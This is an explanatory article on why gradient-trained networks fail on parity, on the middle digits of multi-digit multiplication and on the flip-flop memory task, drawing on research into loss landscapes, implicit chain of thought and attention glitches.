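Adding units no longer helps when the input has 30 bits. In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) picked a secret subset of the bits at random and trained a network to output the parity of that subset. The network had ten times as many units as there were bits, more than enough to represent the answer. It did worse as the number of bits rose, and at around 30 bits its accuracy was still no better than chance after a reasonable training time.

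The examples contain all the information needed to find the secret subset. Each one gives an equation: the input's bits in that subset add up to an odd (or even) number. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) note in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving simultaneous equations, can identify the subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of bits. Since the network can represent the answer and the data determines it, the fault must lie in the training method.

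### How little the slope depends on the answer

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues traced the failure to the slopes. With d bits there are 2ᵈ possible subsets, and so 2ᵈ possible targets. They asked how much the slope at a given setting of the weights varies from one target to another, and proved that

average over targets of ‖slope − average slope‖² ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

where G is a limit on how sensitive the network's output is to its weights.

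The proof is short for the squared loss. The slope is the average, over all inputs, of (output − correct answer) × (sensitivity of the output to the weights). The target affects the slope only through its correlation with the sensitivities. If "odd" counts as −1 and "even" as +1, any two different parities have zero correlation, because they agree on exactly half of all inputs. One pattern of sensitivities cannot correlate strongly with many mutually uncorrelated targets. The squares of its correlations with the 2ᵈ parities add up to at most G², so the average square is at most G²/2ᵈ.

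For 30 bits, the slope for one target typically differs from the average slope by no more than G/2¹⁵, or about G/33,000. Estimating the slope from a random batch of 1,000 examples can introduce an error of about G/32, a thousand times larger. Training therefore changes the network's weights in almost the same way whatever the secret subset is, so the network cannot find the right one.

The bound applies to a network of any design, so extra width does not help here as it does when a student network learns to copy a teacher network. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that local minima and saddle points did not seem to be the source of the failures they studied. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (2025) gives a similar bound for other collections of targets, whose members are only nearly independent of one another.

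The bound is an average over targets, so it doesn't show whether one particular parity, such as the parity of all the bits, is hard to learn. Shoshani and Shamir proved that it is, for networks with one hidden layer, standard random starting weights and a little random noise added at each training step. The number of steps needed to make any real progress grows exponentially with the number of bits in the parity. The slopes are large at some settings of the weights, but a random start almost never lands near them. The theorem's constants are loose, so it doesn't guarantee failure within 1,000 steps for parities of fewer than about 125 bits, although in experiments training fails with far fewer.

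Both results depend on assumptions about the training. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that stochastic gradient descent can learn parities in a reasonable time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are carefully chosen. A small batch carries information about individual examples that is lost in an average over all inputs. According to Shoshani and Shamir, the networks in such constructions are contrived so that training in effect carries out Gaussian elimination. The claim that gradient descent cannot learn parity is therefore true of ordinary networks with ordinary starting weights, but not of every network one could design.

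A more practical remedy is to give the network the intermediate answers during training. In another experiment, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues showed a network several pictures at once, each of a sloping line, and asked whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. They trained one version only on the final answer and another also on the slope of each line. The version with the extra labels learned much faster, even though they trained it for only 2,500 steps and the other for 20,000. When each input contained enough pictures, the version trained only on the final answer made no progress.

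### Hard targets without bad minima

When a network trained on the parity function stops improving, it looks just like a network stuck in a bad local minimum. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a target function can be this hard to learn even when there are no bad local minima.

They studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in small groups, then combine the results until one output is left. Each step adds up weighted products of its inputs. Unlike a deep linear network, a tree tensor network can compute any logical formula that uses each input bit once, including parity.

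The main theorem of Furman and colleagues covers every target that the network can represent, with the squared loss averaged over all inputs. By this theorem, every local minimum is a global one if it is also minimum-norm, meaning that no other weights compute the same function with a smaller sum of squares. Training that starts at a minimum-norm point stays at such points, at least when the steps are extremely small, which makes this condition less restrictive. Even without the condition, any weights that don't fit the target perfectly can be moved to a lower loss along a path on which the loss never rises. They checked the theorem in Lean.

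Yet these networks include the parity functions, which gradient descent cannot learn efficiently from slopes of limited precision. So bad minima cannot explain in general why some targets are hard to learn.

Furman and colleagues suggest that very flat saddle points are the obstacle instead. They examined one for the parity of n bits, where the network gives "odd" and "even" the same score for every input. Within a small distance r of this point, the loss can fall by at most a constant times r^(n/2 + 1). For 32 bits the exponent is 17, so halving r divides this limit by about 131,000.

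The flatness comes from the same property as in the three-bit table: an output that doesn't depend on every bit has no correlation with the parity. At the bottom of the tree, n/2 nodes each take two of the bits as input. As long as one of these nodes is unchanged, the output doesn't depend on that node's two bits. Any improvement therefore depends on a product of at least n/2 small changes, much as improving the three-layer linear network required changing all three of its weights.

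This explanation is plausible, but Furman and colleagues did not prove that training passes close to this saddle, or that the time lost there accounts for the difficulty. Also, the known hardness result for these networks is about finding an unknown subset of the bits, while the saddle occurs in learning the parity of all the bits.

### What this means for large networks

Wide networks usually reach a low training loss, and the results on splitting units give part of the reason. There are also proofs for extreme widths. Nguyen and Hein had shown that if one layer has at least as many units as there are training examples, almost all local minima are global for certain smooth units. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018) found exceptions in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, but proved that training could leave them along a path that never raises the loss, as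 long as the layers after the wide one do not widen again. The noise in stochastic gradient descent makes it likely that training eventually leaves them. Large language models have far more training examples than units in any layer, so these proofs do not cover them.

A training run that ends short of the best solution may be only slightly worse than the best. *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes* (Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues, 2025) found that small networks often end up in long, almost flat channels, where the loss keeps falling but too slowly to notice. These channels look like local minima unless they are inspected carefully, and the losses in them were about the same as at ordinary minima.

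When the loss of a large network stops falling, it is hard to know why. Safran and Shamir established that their networks were in true minima by calculating how the loss curved in every direction. For a student network with 20 units and 20 inputs, this takes a table of 160,000 numbers. For a network with 100 billion weights, the full table would have 10²² entries.

Simpler checks can still narrow down the cause. If the problem is a bad minimum, new starting weights should sometimes give a better result, as they did for the students of Huang and colleagues, and a few extra units may help. If the problem is a plateau, longer training should eventually help. If the slopes carry almost no information about the target, none of these changes is likely to work, but labels for the intermediate steps might. The same question arises for a transformer that learns part of multiplication and then stalls.

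Bad minima are a more natural explanation for incomplete solutions than for occasional errors. A student network with a reversed unit is probably somewhat wrong on most inputs, rather than right on nearly all and badly wrong on a few. A network that avoids every bad minimum can still make errors, because a low training loss only means that it does well on the training examples.

For example, suppose a network trains on every input in the three-bit table except 1, 1, 1. The rule "odd number of ones" fits all seven training examples, but so does the rule "exactly one 1". Both rules have a training loss of zero, so both are global optima, but they give opposite answers for 1, 1, 1.

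## A transformer that learns part of multiplication

A small transformer trained to multiply four-digit numbers learns the first digit of the answer and the last three, but not the four in between. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a network of the same size that learned the whole task, and concludes that ordinary training gets stuck in a local optimum. The experiments show what the failed network lacks, but not whether it is in a local optimum.

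### One product by hand

Take 8331 × 5015, one of the examples in the paper. Numbering the digits from the right, starting at 0, gives a₀ = 1, a₁ = 3, a₂ = 3 and a₃ = 8 for the first number, and b₀ = 5, b₁ = 1, b₂ = 0 and b₃ = 5 for the second. The product of aᵢ and bⱼ belongs in column i + j of the answer. For each column k, Bai and colleagues define

sₖ = the sum of all products aᵢbⱼ with i + j = k

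ĉₖ = sₖ + the carry from column k − 1

The last digit of ĉₖ is the answer's digit in column k, and the rest of ĉₖ is the carry to the next column.

| Column | Digit products | Sum sₖ | Carry in | Running sum ĉₖ | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1·5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 3·5 + 1·1 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 |
| 2 | 3·5 + 3·1 + 1·0 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 |
| 3 | 8·5 + 3·1 + 3·0 + 1·5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 |
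| 4 | 8·1 + 3·0 + 3·5 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 |
| 5 | 8·0 + 3·5 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 |
| 6 | 8·5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 41,779,965.

Column 0 needs two input digits, while column 3 needs all eight. The columns further left also depend on all eight, because carries can reach them from any column to their right. But the first digit of the answer is easy to guess. For example, a four-digit number starting with 83 times a four-digit number starting with 50 always gives a product that starts with 4.

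The middle digits have no such shortcut. Leaving out the 3·1 in column 3 turns 49 into 46, which changes the digit from 9 to 6. This is similar to the parity function, where the answer depends on every relevant bit. Unlike with parity, though, a network that ignores one product will still get the digit right more often than by chance, because 27 of the 100 possible pairs of digits have a product that ends in 0.

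### What ordinary training learns

Bai and colleagues trained a network with two layers and four attention heads per layer (heads are attention operations that run side by side). They started from random weights and used 80,800 products as training data. They wrote all numbers with the last digit first, so that the network could produce the answer's digits in the same order as a person doing long multiplication.

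The network stopped improving after 13 passes through the training data, when it got about 81% of individual digits right but under 1% of whole products. Continuing to 60 passes made no difference, and a network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer did no better.

Plotting the loss separately for each digit showed where training stalled. The network quickly learned columns 0, 1 and 7, and later column 2, but never columns 3 to 6. In 41,779,965, it could learn to produce the 4 at the start and the 965 at the end, but not the 1779 in the middle. Large language models also have trouble with the middle digits of products, according to the survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026).

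### Training with steps that disappear

The successful network learned by a method called implicit chain of thought, which Deng, Choi and Shieber had introduced in 2024. At first, each training example includes the written work. For 8331 × 5015, this consists of the rows of a long multiplication and their running total:

- 8331 × 5 = 41,655
- 8331 × 10 = 83,310, which brings the total to 124,965
- 8331 × 0 = 0, which leaves the total at 124,965
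- 8331 × 5000 = 41,655,000

After each pass through the training data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more tokens from the start of the written steps, until only the question and the answer remained. The network therefore had to do more and more of the calculation internally. After 13 passes, it got all 1,000 test products right without writing any steps.

This result rules out some explanations for the first network's failure. Two layers are enough, since both networks have the same form and read the same input. The first network also failed on the products it had trained on, so its problem was not memorising examples and failing on new ones. In the terms of the first section, most of its error is optimisation error, because better weights exist and training did not find them.

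### How the successful network works

To find out what the two networks had learned, Bai and colleagues replaced one input digit at a time and measured how much the scores for each answer digit changed. In the successful network, the input digits affected the answer digits they should. In the other, some of the links to the middle answer digits were missing.

They then tried to read the running sum ĉₖ from each network's internal vectors with a simple linear formula, called a probe. The probe was much more accurate on the successful network. This shows that the successful network's vectors contain information about the running sum, but not that the network uses it.

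Maps of the attention weights, averaged over 1,000 products, suggested how the model multiplies. In the first layer, each head typically combines one digit from each number and stores the result at the current position in the text. In the second layer, the heads collect the stored results needed for the next answer digit.

For column 2, for example, the network needs the pairs a₁b₁ and a₀b₂, among others. The first layer stores them both at the position of b₂ before the network starts writing the answer. When the network reaches column 2, the second layer retrieves them. It also retrieves the pairs that determine the carry, which the first layer stored at another position.

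An attention head can only take weighted averages of vectors, so it can't multiply two digits directly. But the average of two digits' vectors can be different for every pair, so later parts of the network can work out the product from it.

In its final layer, the successful network also arranges the ten digits in two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd. A disturbance within one pentagon would change the digit without changing whether it is even or odd.

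In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) found errors of this kind in Qwen3.5-2B, a small language model from Alibaba. When the model got the tens digit of a product wrong, the wrong digit had the same parity (even or odd) as the correct one 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. But they did not examine the model's internal vectors, and similarly sized models from Google and Meta did not show the pattern.

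### Repairing ordinary training

If the first network failed because it never learned to compute the running sum, teaching it that sum directly should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear formula to two attention heads in the second layer and trained its output, zₖ, to match ĉₖ:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ · average of (zₖ − ĉₖ)²

Here λ is the weight of the added term, called an auxiliary loss. For 8331 × 5015, the targets are the running sums in the table: 5, 16, 19, 49, 27, 17, 41 and 4. The network reached 99% accuracy without being shown any written steps. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, with column 5 last.

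The repair is similar to what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did when they gave a network the slope of each line as well as the final parity. In both cases, someone had to know in advance which intermediate results would be useful. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that their added loss is specific to multiplication.

### Whether the network is in a local optimum

The weights that ordinary training reaches are not the best possible, because the successful network's weights would give a lower loss. Bai and colleagues inferred that these weights were a local optimum because the loss had stopped falling, but a loss can also stop falling on a plateau or near a saddle point. Safran and Shamir checked the curvature of the loss for their small networks, but Bai and colleagues did not. The middle digits still produced nonzero slopes after the loss had stalled. At a true minimum, the slopes from different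 examples would have to cancel out, and the plots do not show whether they did.

Student networks stuck in bad minima usually did better with one or two extra units, but making the transformer much larger made no difference. Neither did over four times as much training. Labels for intermediate results did help, as they did with parity. These results fit a bad minimum no better than they fit a plateau where the slopes contain little usable information about the middle digits.

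UChicago News' *Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?* made the stronger claim that a model without a way to store and retrieve intermediate results stays stuck "no matter how long it trains or how large it scales". An earlier experiment suggests that the choice of training examples also matters. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained networks to multiply five-digit numbers without showing them intermediate results. They tried adding layers, writing the answers with the last digit first, and using a larger share of easy examples, in which the second number had only one nonzero digit.

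| Changes | Products correct |
|---|---|
| None (one layer) | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and more easy examples | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Easy examples need only one row of long multiplication, so the network can learn digit products and carries from them before it has to add several rows together. Too many easy examples also hurt, because the training data then included too few hard ones.

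The 12-layer network of Bai and colleagues failed too. Its setup was much like the third row of the table, with many layers and reversed answers but no added easy examples. The mix of training examples may therefore explain much of its failure, although the comparison is inexact because the two teams used different networks and numbers of different lengths.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, reports 99.9% with only more layers and reversed answers, which seems to contradict the 8.7% in the table. The follow-up may have used the easy examples without mentioning them. Its figures with and without reversed answers, 99.9% and 79.1%, are the same as those for 12-layer networks in the 2024 paper, which appear to include the easy examples.

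### Multiplication on a grid

Bai and colleagues attribute the difficulty to long-range dependencies, meaning that an answer digit depends on input digits far from it in the text. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that these dependencies come from writing the numbers in a line and having the network compute each digit in a fixed number of layers. In long multiplication on paper, by contrast, each step involves only a few neighboring digits.

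Wei writes the numbers in binary and puts the digit products in a grid, with aᵢbⱼ in row i and column j. At each step, every value outside the first column moves one cell down and one to the left. In the first column, each cell keeps its remainder after division by 2 and passes the carry to the cell below. For 3 × 3, which is 11 × 11 in binary, all four digit products are 1, and the first column changes as follows:

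| Place value | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the first step, the two products from the second column arrive in the rows for 2 and 4. The other two steps only move carries. The result is 1001 in binary, or 9.

Wei trained a network with 321 weights to predict each cell's next value from the cell and its eight neighbours. The training problems used numbers of 2 to 6 bits. When Wei ran the network repeatedly and rounded every value to a whole number after each step, it got every test product right, including products of 4,096-bit numbers.

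Wei reports only random tests, with 50 products for each length above 16 bits. Fifty products on their own can't exclude an error rate of about 5%. Checking the network on every neighbourhood that can occur would prove it correct for numbers of any length. There are only a few thousand of these, because under the correct rule values in the first column never exceed 3 and all other cells contain 0 or 1.

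This network had an easier task than Bai and colleagues' network. Its input already contained the digit products, its training data included the correct result of every step, and it could take as many steps as it needed (4,106 for the longest numbers). Wei tested only binary numbers and notes that decimal carries may need a more complex encoding.

The grid alone was not enough either. Transformers given the same grid and the same kind of training learned to predict a single step perfectly, but failed on longer numbers when they had to repeat that step. Wei attributes this to attention, which spreads its weights over the whole grid, so weights learned on small grids no longer work on larger ones. By this account, the layout and the type of network have to suit each other.

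The two papers disagree less than they seem to. The digit in column 3 depends on all eight input digits in any layout, as Bai and colleagues say, but Wei is right that no single step has to combine them all. The grid experiment does not show that a network can learn multiplication from final answers alone, the task on which Bai and colleagues' network stalled. Qiu and colleagues' transformers almost managed this with numbers written in a line, but only for one fixed length. The grid network's clearest advantage is that it also works on numbers much longer than those it trained on.

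### Current language models

In 2024, Qiu and colleagues found that GPT-4 got 6% of four-by-four-digit products right and none of the five-by-five-digit ones. Newer models do much better, even without written reasoning. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda had models answer 1,000 four-digit problems immediately (*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, 2026). GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, Claude Opus 4.6 65.7% and GPT-5.2 33.2%. The test conditions varied too much to rank the models, and all three are older than the current generation.

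Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak (2026), in *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs*, measured the difficulty of a multiplication by multiplying the total number of digits by the number of nonzero digits. This gives 56 for 8331 × 5015 and 100 for two five-digit numbers without zeros. The models' accuracy fell sharply as this number rose, and was often close to zero above 100. The models could read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time, even from images or audio, so misreading was not the main cause of the errors.

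Models that can write out their work handle longer numbers. In *LLM Mental Math*, sanand0 (2025) informally tested models on seven products, five times each. In a June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 answers right, including a product of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved that product in May 2025, but the answer key was wrong then because JavaScript had rounded the correct answer.

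Written steps help only if the network can do each of them. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a network with about 10.6 million weights that learned to split a product into simple parts, such as 900 × 40. It worked out the parts correctly but then had to add as many as nine of them in one step. It got no multi-digit products right, and for 983 × 43 it gave 43,992 instead of 42,269.

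A calculator or a short program makes the multiplication exact, but the model still has to use the tool correctly. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested this with additions of numbers up to 100 digits long. Accuracy dropped well below 100% on longer numbers for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code. That version made its few errors when it ran no code or copied the program's answer incorrectly.

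## A one-bit memory task with rare errors that resist removal

The multiplication network got the same digits wrong on almost every problem. Other transformers solve a task almost perfectly but fail on an occasional input. In *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) studied these errors, which they call attention glitches, using a task that only requires remembering one bit. They trained 10,625 transformers and found many changes that made the errors rarer, but none that reliably removed them. A much smaller network of an older type made no errors.

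### The task

A flip-flop is an electronic circuit that stores one bit. In the task based on it, each string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w means "write the next bit to memory", i means "ignore the next bit", and r means "read", so the bit after r must be the last one written. For example:

w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 i 0 r ?

The last write stored a 1, so the answer is 1. Tracking a carry in addition or a variable in a program takes the same operation.

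Each training string had 512 symbols, made up of 256 instructions, each paired with a bit. On average, 80% of the instructions were ignores, 10% were writes and 10% were reads. The standard network had six layers and 19 million weights and trained on 160,000 strings. Because results varied so much, Liu and colleagues trained 500 copies of it, and usually at least 25 of each variant.

### Errors on unusual strings

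Except for a few that had not finished learning, the transformers made no errors on the 26,508 reads in 1,000 new strings from the same mix. Liu and colleagues then tested them on sparse strings, in which 98% of the instructions were ignores, and on dense strings, in which only 10% were.

Any of these strings could have occurred in training, but most were very unlikely to. The stated probabilities imply that only about 50 of the 4.2 million reads in training followed at least 50 ignores in a row, compared with three in ten reads in the sparse strings. Dense strings are unusual because they have about 115 writes each, rather than the 26 or so typical of training.

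The transformers made scattered errors on both kinds. The error rate differed greatly between runs of the same design with different random starting weights or training strings. It also rose and fell sharply within a single run, even after the network had stopped making errors on ordinary strings.

The older network was an LSTM (long short-term memory), a type of recurrent network that reads one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state. It had 133,000 weights and trained for a twentieth as many steps. It made no errors on the sparse or dense strings in any of 100 runs. Each set had about 350,000 reads, so an error rate of even one in 100,000 on such strings is unlikely, though this doesn't prove that the rate is zero.

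The task suits a recurrent network because the network can learn to overwrite its state at each write and keep it at each ignore. The same rule works after 5 ignores or 500. A transformer has no such running state within a layer, so it has to find the last write among everything that came before.

### How attention misses the last write

If the transformers used only the most recent symbols, that would not explain all their errors. It would account for errors after long runs of ignores, but not for errors on dense strings, where the last write is usually close. The transformers also got most reads in the sparse strings right.

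A better explanation starts from how softmax divides attention. Suppose that the right symbol's score is higher than every other symbol's by g. With n symbols in total, its weight is

e^g / (e^g + n − 1)

With g = 5, the weight falls quickly as the string grows:

| Symbols | Weight on the right one | Weight on all the others |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 6% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 512 | 23% | 77% |
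| 10,000 | 1.5% | 98.5% |

To keep the same weight with ten times as many symbols, g has to rise by about 2.3. But the network's parameters are fixed after training, which limits how large g can get. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the weight inevitably shrinks as the number of symbols grows in transformers whose inputs come from a finite vocabulary.

Attention that is spread thinly does not always cause an error, because later parts of the network can amplify the remaining signal if the ignored bits add nothing to the output. Older writes are more likely to cause errors because they carry bits of the same kind as the answer.

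As an invented example, suppose g = 3, so the last write counts about 20 times as much as each older write, and ignored bits count for nothing. The network then gives the wrong answer if older writes of the wrong bit outnumber those of the right bit by at least 21. This happens about once in 100,000 reads when there are 25 older writes, as near the end of a training string, and about once in 40 reads when there are 114, as near the end of a dense string. Such a network would look perfect in training, and its errors on dense strings would seem random because they would depend on the exact mix of older bits.

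Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, separated thinning from other faults in a different task, which was to pick the highest-priority item from a set. A network trained on sets of at most 16 items was right on only 42% of sets of 4,096. When Mohsenvand replaced its soft count of higher-priority rivals with an exact one, without retraining, it was right on at least 99.96%. The network had learned the right comparisons, and the soft count had caused nearly all the errors. Exact reading does not fix every fault, because learned scores can be too imprecise to separate close candidates, and small errors can build up in networks that repeatedly feed their results back into themselves.

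Thinning also does not explain every memory failure. *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026) describes a task in which models compare a letter with the one N places earlier. Two predictions of the thinning explanation failed on this task, and a version of softmax designed to prevent thinning did not help. Sharpening the attention of trained models made them worse at the task, because they were using the weight on other positions to compute the answer.

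### Sharp attention on the wrong symbol

Liu and colleagues tried to prevent thinning by adding a loss term that penalised spread-out attention. The networks learned to concentrate their attention on a few symbols, but sometimes on the wrong ones.

They analysed how this can happen in a network with one layer and one head that represents each position by a number that grows steadily along the string. At position t, the score of an earlier position j then includes a term c·t·j, where c depends on the weights.

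- If c is positive, take a string with one write at the start and only ignores after it. The term is c·t for the write but c·t² for the newest symbol. In a long enough string the newest symbol wins, although it contains nothing useful.
- If c is negative, take a string with one write at the start and another just before the end. The term is now hugely negative for the second write, so the outdated first write wins.

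Only c = 0 works at every length. Training on strings of limited length does not force c to be exactly zero, because a small enough value causes no errors on those strings.

Liu and colleagues observed this drift in a one-layer network trained on strings of 500 symbols. They gave it two writes followed by 800 symbols it should ignore. At first it correctly attended to the second write, but later its attention moved to the most recent symbols.

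Another network with sharpened attention learned to attend to the first write instead of the last. Liu and colleagues describe this as a bad local minimum, though they did not prove that it was one. They found it more often when they trained on denser strings.

### What a transformer could learn

A transformer with two layers and one head per layer can represent a perfect solution for strings of any fixed length T. Liu and colleagues proved this by choosing the weights by hand. The first layer marks every bit that directly follows a w. The second layer gives position j the score

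c · (m + j/T)

where m is 1 for a marked bit and 0 otherwise. The fraction j/T is never more than 1, so marked bits beat unmarked ones, and the latest marked bit beats the earlier ones. Neighbouring positions differ by only c/T, so c has to be very large, roughly proportional to T·log T, before softmax puts nearly all the weight on one position. Weights chosen for 512 symbols may therefore be too small for much longer strings.

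So the glitches occur even in networks that are large and complex enough for the task. They also don't require a bad local optimum, since most of the transformers made no errors on the training mix. When only about 50 reads in 4.2 million follow a long run of ignores, weights that get some of them wrong have almost the same training loss as perfect weights, so gradient descent pushes the network only weakly toward the perfect ones.

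### Comparing the remedies

Adding rare strings to the training data helped transformers most:

| Change | Effect on errors |
|---|---|
| Training on ordinary, sparse and dense strings | Far fewer on all three kinds, and none detected in 6 of 25 runs |
| Randomly blanking half of the numbers that represent the input during training | About 100 times fewer on sparse strings |
| Penalising spread-out attention | About 10 times fewer in the best cases |
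| Using fixed rather than learned position codes | Fewer on dense strings, no clear effect on sparse ones |
| Training 3 or 10 times longer on the usual mix | Fewer on sparse strings, more on dense ones |
| Changing the size of the network | No consistent effect |
| Using an LSTM instead | None detected in 100 runs |

Liu and colleagues also searched for the best combination of regularisation methods (changes to training that discourage fragile solutions, such as the blanking and the penalty on attention). Even the best combinations left some errors, and few settings improved accuracy on both sparse and dense strings.

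Training on the rare strings was easy here because one number, the share of ignores, determines which strings are rare. For ordinary language, nobody has a list of the rare situations that a model will be given. Even with the rare strings in the training data, 19 of the 25 runs made errors.

The network could also write down the stored bit after every instruction, so that it never has to look far back. Liu and colleagues did not test this because earlier work had shown that writing out steps helps with similar tasks. They point out that a glitch could still occur within a single step of reasoning, where the network writes nothing down.

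### Why longer strings are hard

Researchers later developed theories of which tasks a transformer can learn from short strings and then perform on longer ones. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) uses C-RASP, a simple programming language whose programs count how many earlier symbols meet a condition and compare the counts. Under an idealised model of training, if a C-RASP program can solve a task, transformers trained on short inputs will also solve it on longer ones.

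*On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) notes that the flip-flop task has no such program. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) offers the intuition that attention adds up information without regard to order, so it can find the last write only if position strongly affects the attention scores.

Yang, Veseli and colleagues (2026), in *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization*, worked out exactly which tasks with a fixed, finite memory have a C-RASP program, and found a fast way to check whether a given task has one. In their experiments, whether a task had a program predicted success on longer strings better than earlier classifications did. The guarantee covers only tasks that have a program. Transformers tended to fail on the other tasks in experiments, but no theorem shows that they must. The theory also concerns strings longer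 than those seen in training, whereas Liu and colleagues kept the length at 512 and changed the mix of instructions.

### New forms of attention

If ordinary attention causes the errors, changing it should reduce them. *TRA* (Opper, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) introduces threshold relative attention, which first removes every symbol whose score is below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the symbols that remain. If the ignores are removed, the last write is always the nearest symbol, whether 5 or 500 ignores came after it.

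They compared it with eight other designs on Liu and colleagues' test strings, training each network four times. These are five of the results, as the percentage of strings without a single error:

| Design | Ordinary strings | Dense strings | Sparse strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| No position codes | 100 | 0.15 | 99.97 |
| Learned position codes | 100 | 27.4 | 90.6 |
| Rotary position codes, common in language models | 100 | 100 | 72.8 |
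| Forgetting Transformer | 100 | 100 | 93.4 |
| Threshold relative attention | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Every design scored perfectly on ordinary strings, so testing on those alone could not have revealed any difference between them. The perfect scores in the last row are encouraging, but four runs are too few to show that training always succeeds.

*First Passage Attention* (Liu, 2026), by a mathematician who was not involved in the 2023 study, used a looser standard that allowed an error rate of up to 1%. Small transformers with ordinary attention and rotary position codes failed in all 15 runs. The Forgetting Transformer, Selective Attention and Liu's own First Passage Attention passed in all 15, as did an LSTM. In these three attention designs, a new write can reduce the attention that older writes receive.

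Such changes can damage other abilities. Ordinary attention always learned a task that required looking up several stored pairs, but First Passage Attention failed in all 15 runs. It succeeded after Liu removed the new mechanism from the first layer.

### Recurrent and hybrid models

State space models are newer recurrent networks, and *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* proves that they can represent the flip-flop task at any length. But training them does not always produce a perfect solution either. In *The UNDO Flip-Flop* (2026), the state space model Mamba 2 reached 100% accuracy on familiar strings. On unfamiliar ones it reached 96.25% with one layer and 99.05% with two.

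Recurrent networks also have a weakness that attention lacks, because their fixed-size state cannot hold every detail of a long text. Several language models, including Qwen3.5, Jamba and Falcon-H1, therefore combine both kinds of layer. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes the expected roles, with attention copying and recalling earlier text and recurrent layers tracking changes in sequence.

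Combining attention with recurrence may not remove glitches. *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which hybrid models read a text and then answered a question using only one of their two kinds of memory. The models could not use the recurrent state to look things up, so hybrids apparently still depend on attention to recall earlier details. A recurrent state can hold a single changing bit much more easily, so hybrids could still do well on the flip-flop task.

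In experiments for *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), removing the recurrent layers' ability to reverse the sign of stored values barely affected recall but made the models substantially worse at tracking changes.

### Glitches in language models

Liu and colleagues suggested, but did not claim to have shown, that attention glitches cause some of the reasoning errors of large language models. They also translated the task into English, with Alice turning a light on or off while Bob eats fruit. Models of up to 20 billion weights, all from 2023 or earlier, could often identify whether the light was on. Their accuracy fell as the story grew longer, although larger models generally did better.

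Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Born a Transformer*, came closer to testing the suggestion. One of their tasks asks which symbol followed the last occurrence of a given symbol, which is essentially the flip-flop task. They took a 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on strings of up to 100 symbols. On strings of 101 to 200 symbols, it made no errors on the tasks that have a C-RASP program, such as finding what followed the first occurrence, but it did make errors on the tasks that have none, including the last-occurrence task. Training on ordinary text had not removed the limitation, at least in this one fairly small model.

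They also had versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 copy meaningless text of about 500 tokens. When a copy went wrong, the error almost always began at a token that was followed by different tokens in different places. This fits what researchers know about how transformers copy, which is by finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and repeating what came next. If the token occurs several times, attention has to select the correct occurrence, much as it has to select the correct write instruction in the memory task.

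*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) tested small language models on text that gave one key the value "apple" and, much later, another key the value "banana". When asked for the first value, the models often gave the wrong one. With 1,024 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B got 0 of 400 questions right. Repeating the correct value near the question raised its score to 399.

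With 256 tokens of filler, a linear formula could recover the correct value from the model's final layer in 74% of the cases the model got wrong, compared with about 2% by chance. The information had reached the final layer, but the model did not use it, so this failure is not quite the same as attention missing a write. Karim and colleagues limit their main claims to artificial tasks.

Evidence from very long inputs points more directly to thinning. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) argues that thinning causes models to miss the right document in a huge collection, and tests versions of softmax that sharpen attention as the collection grows.

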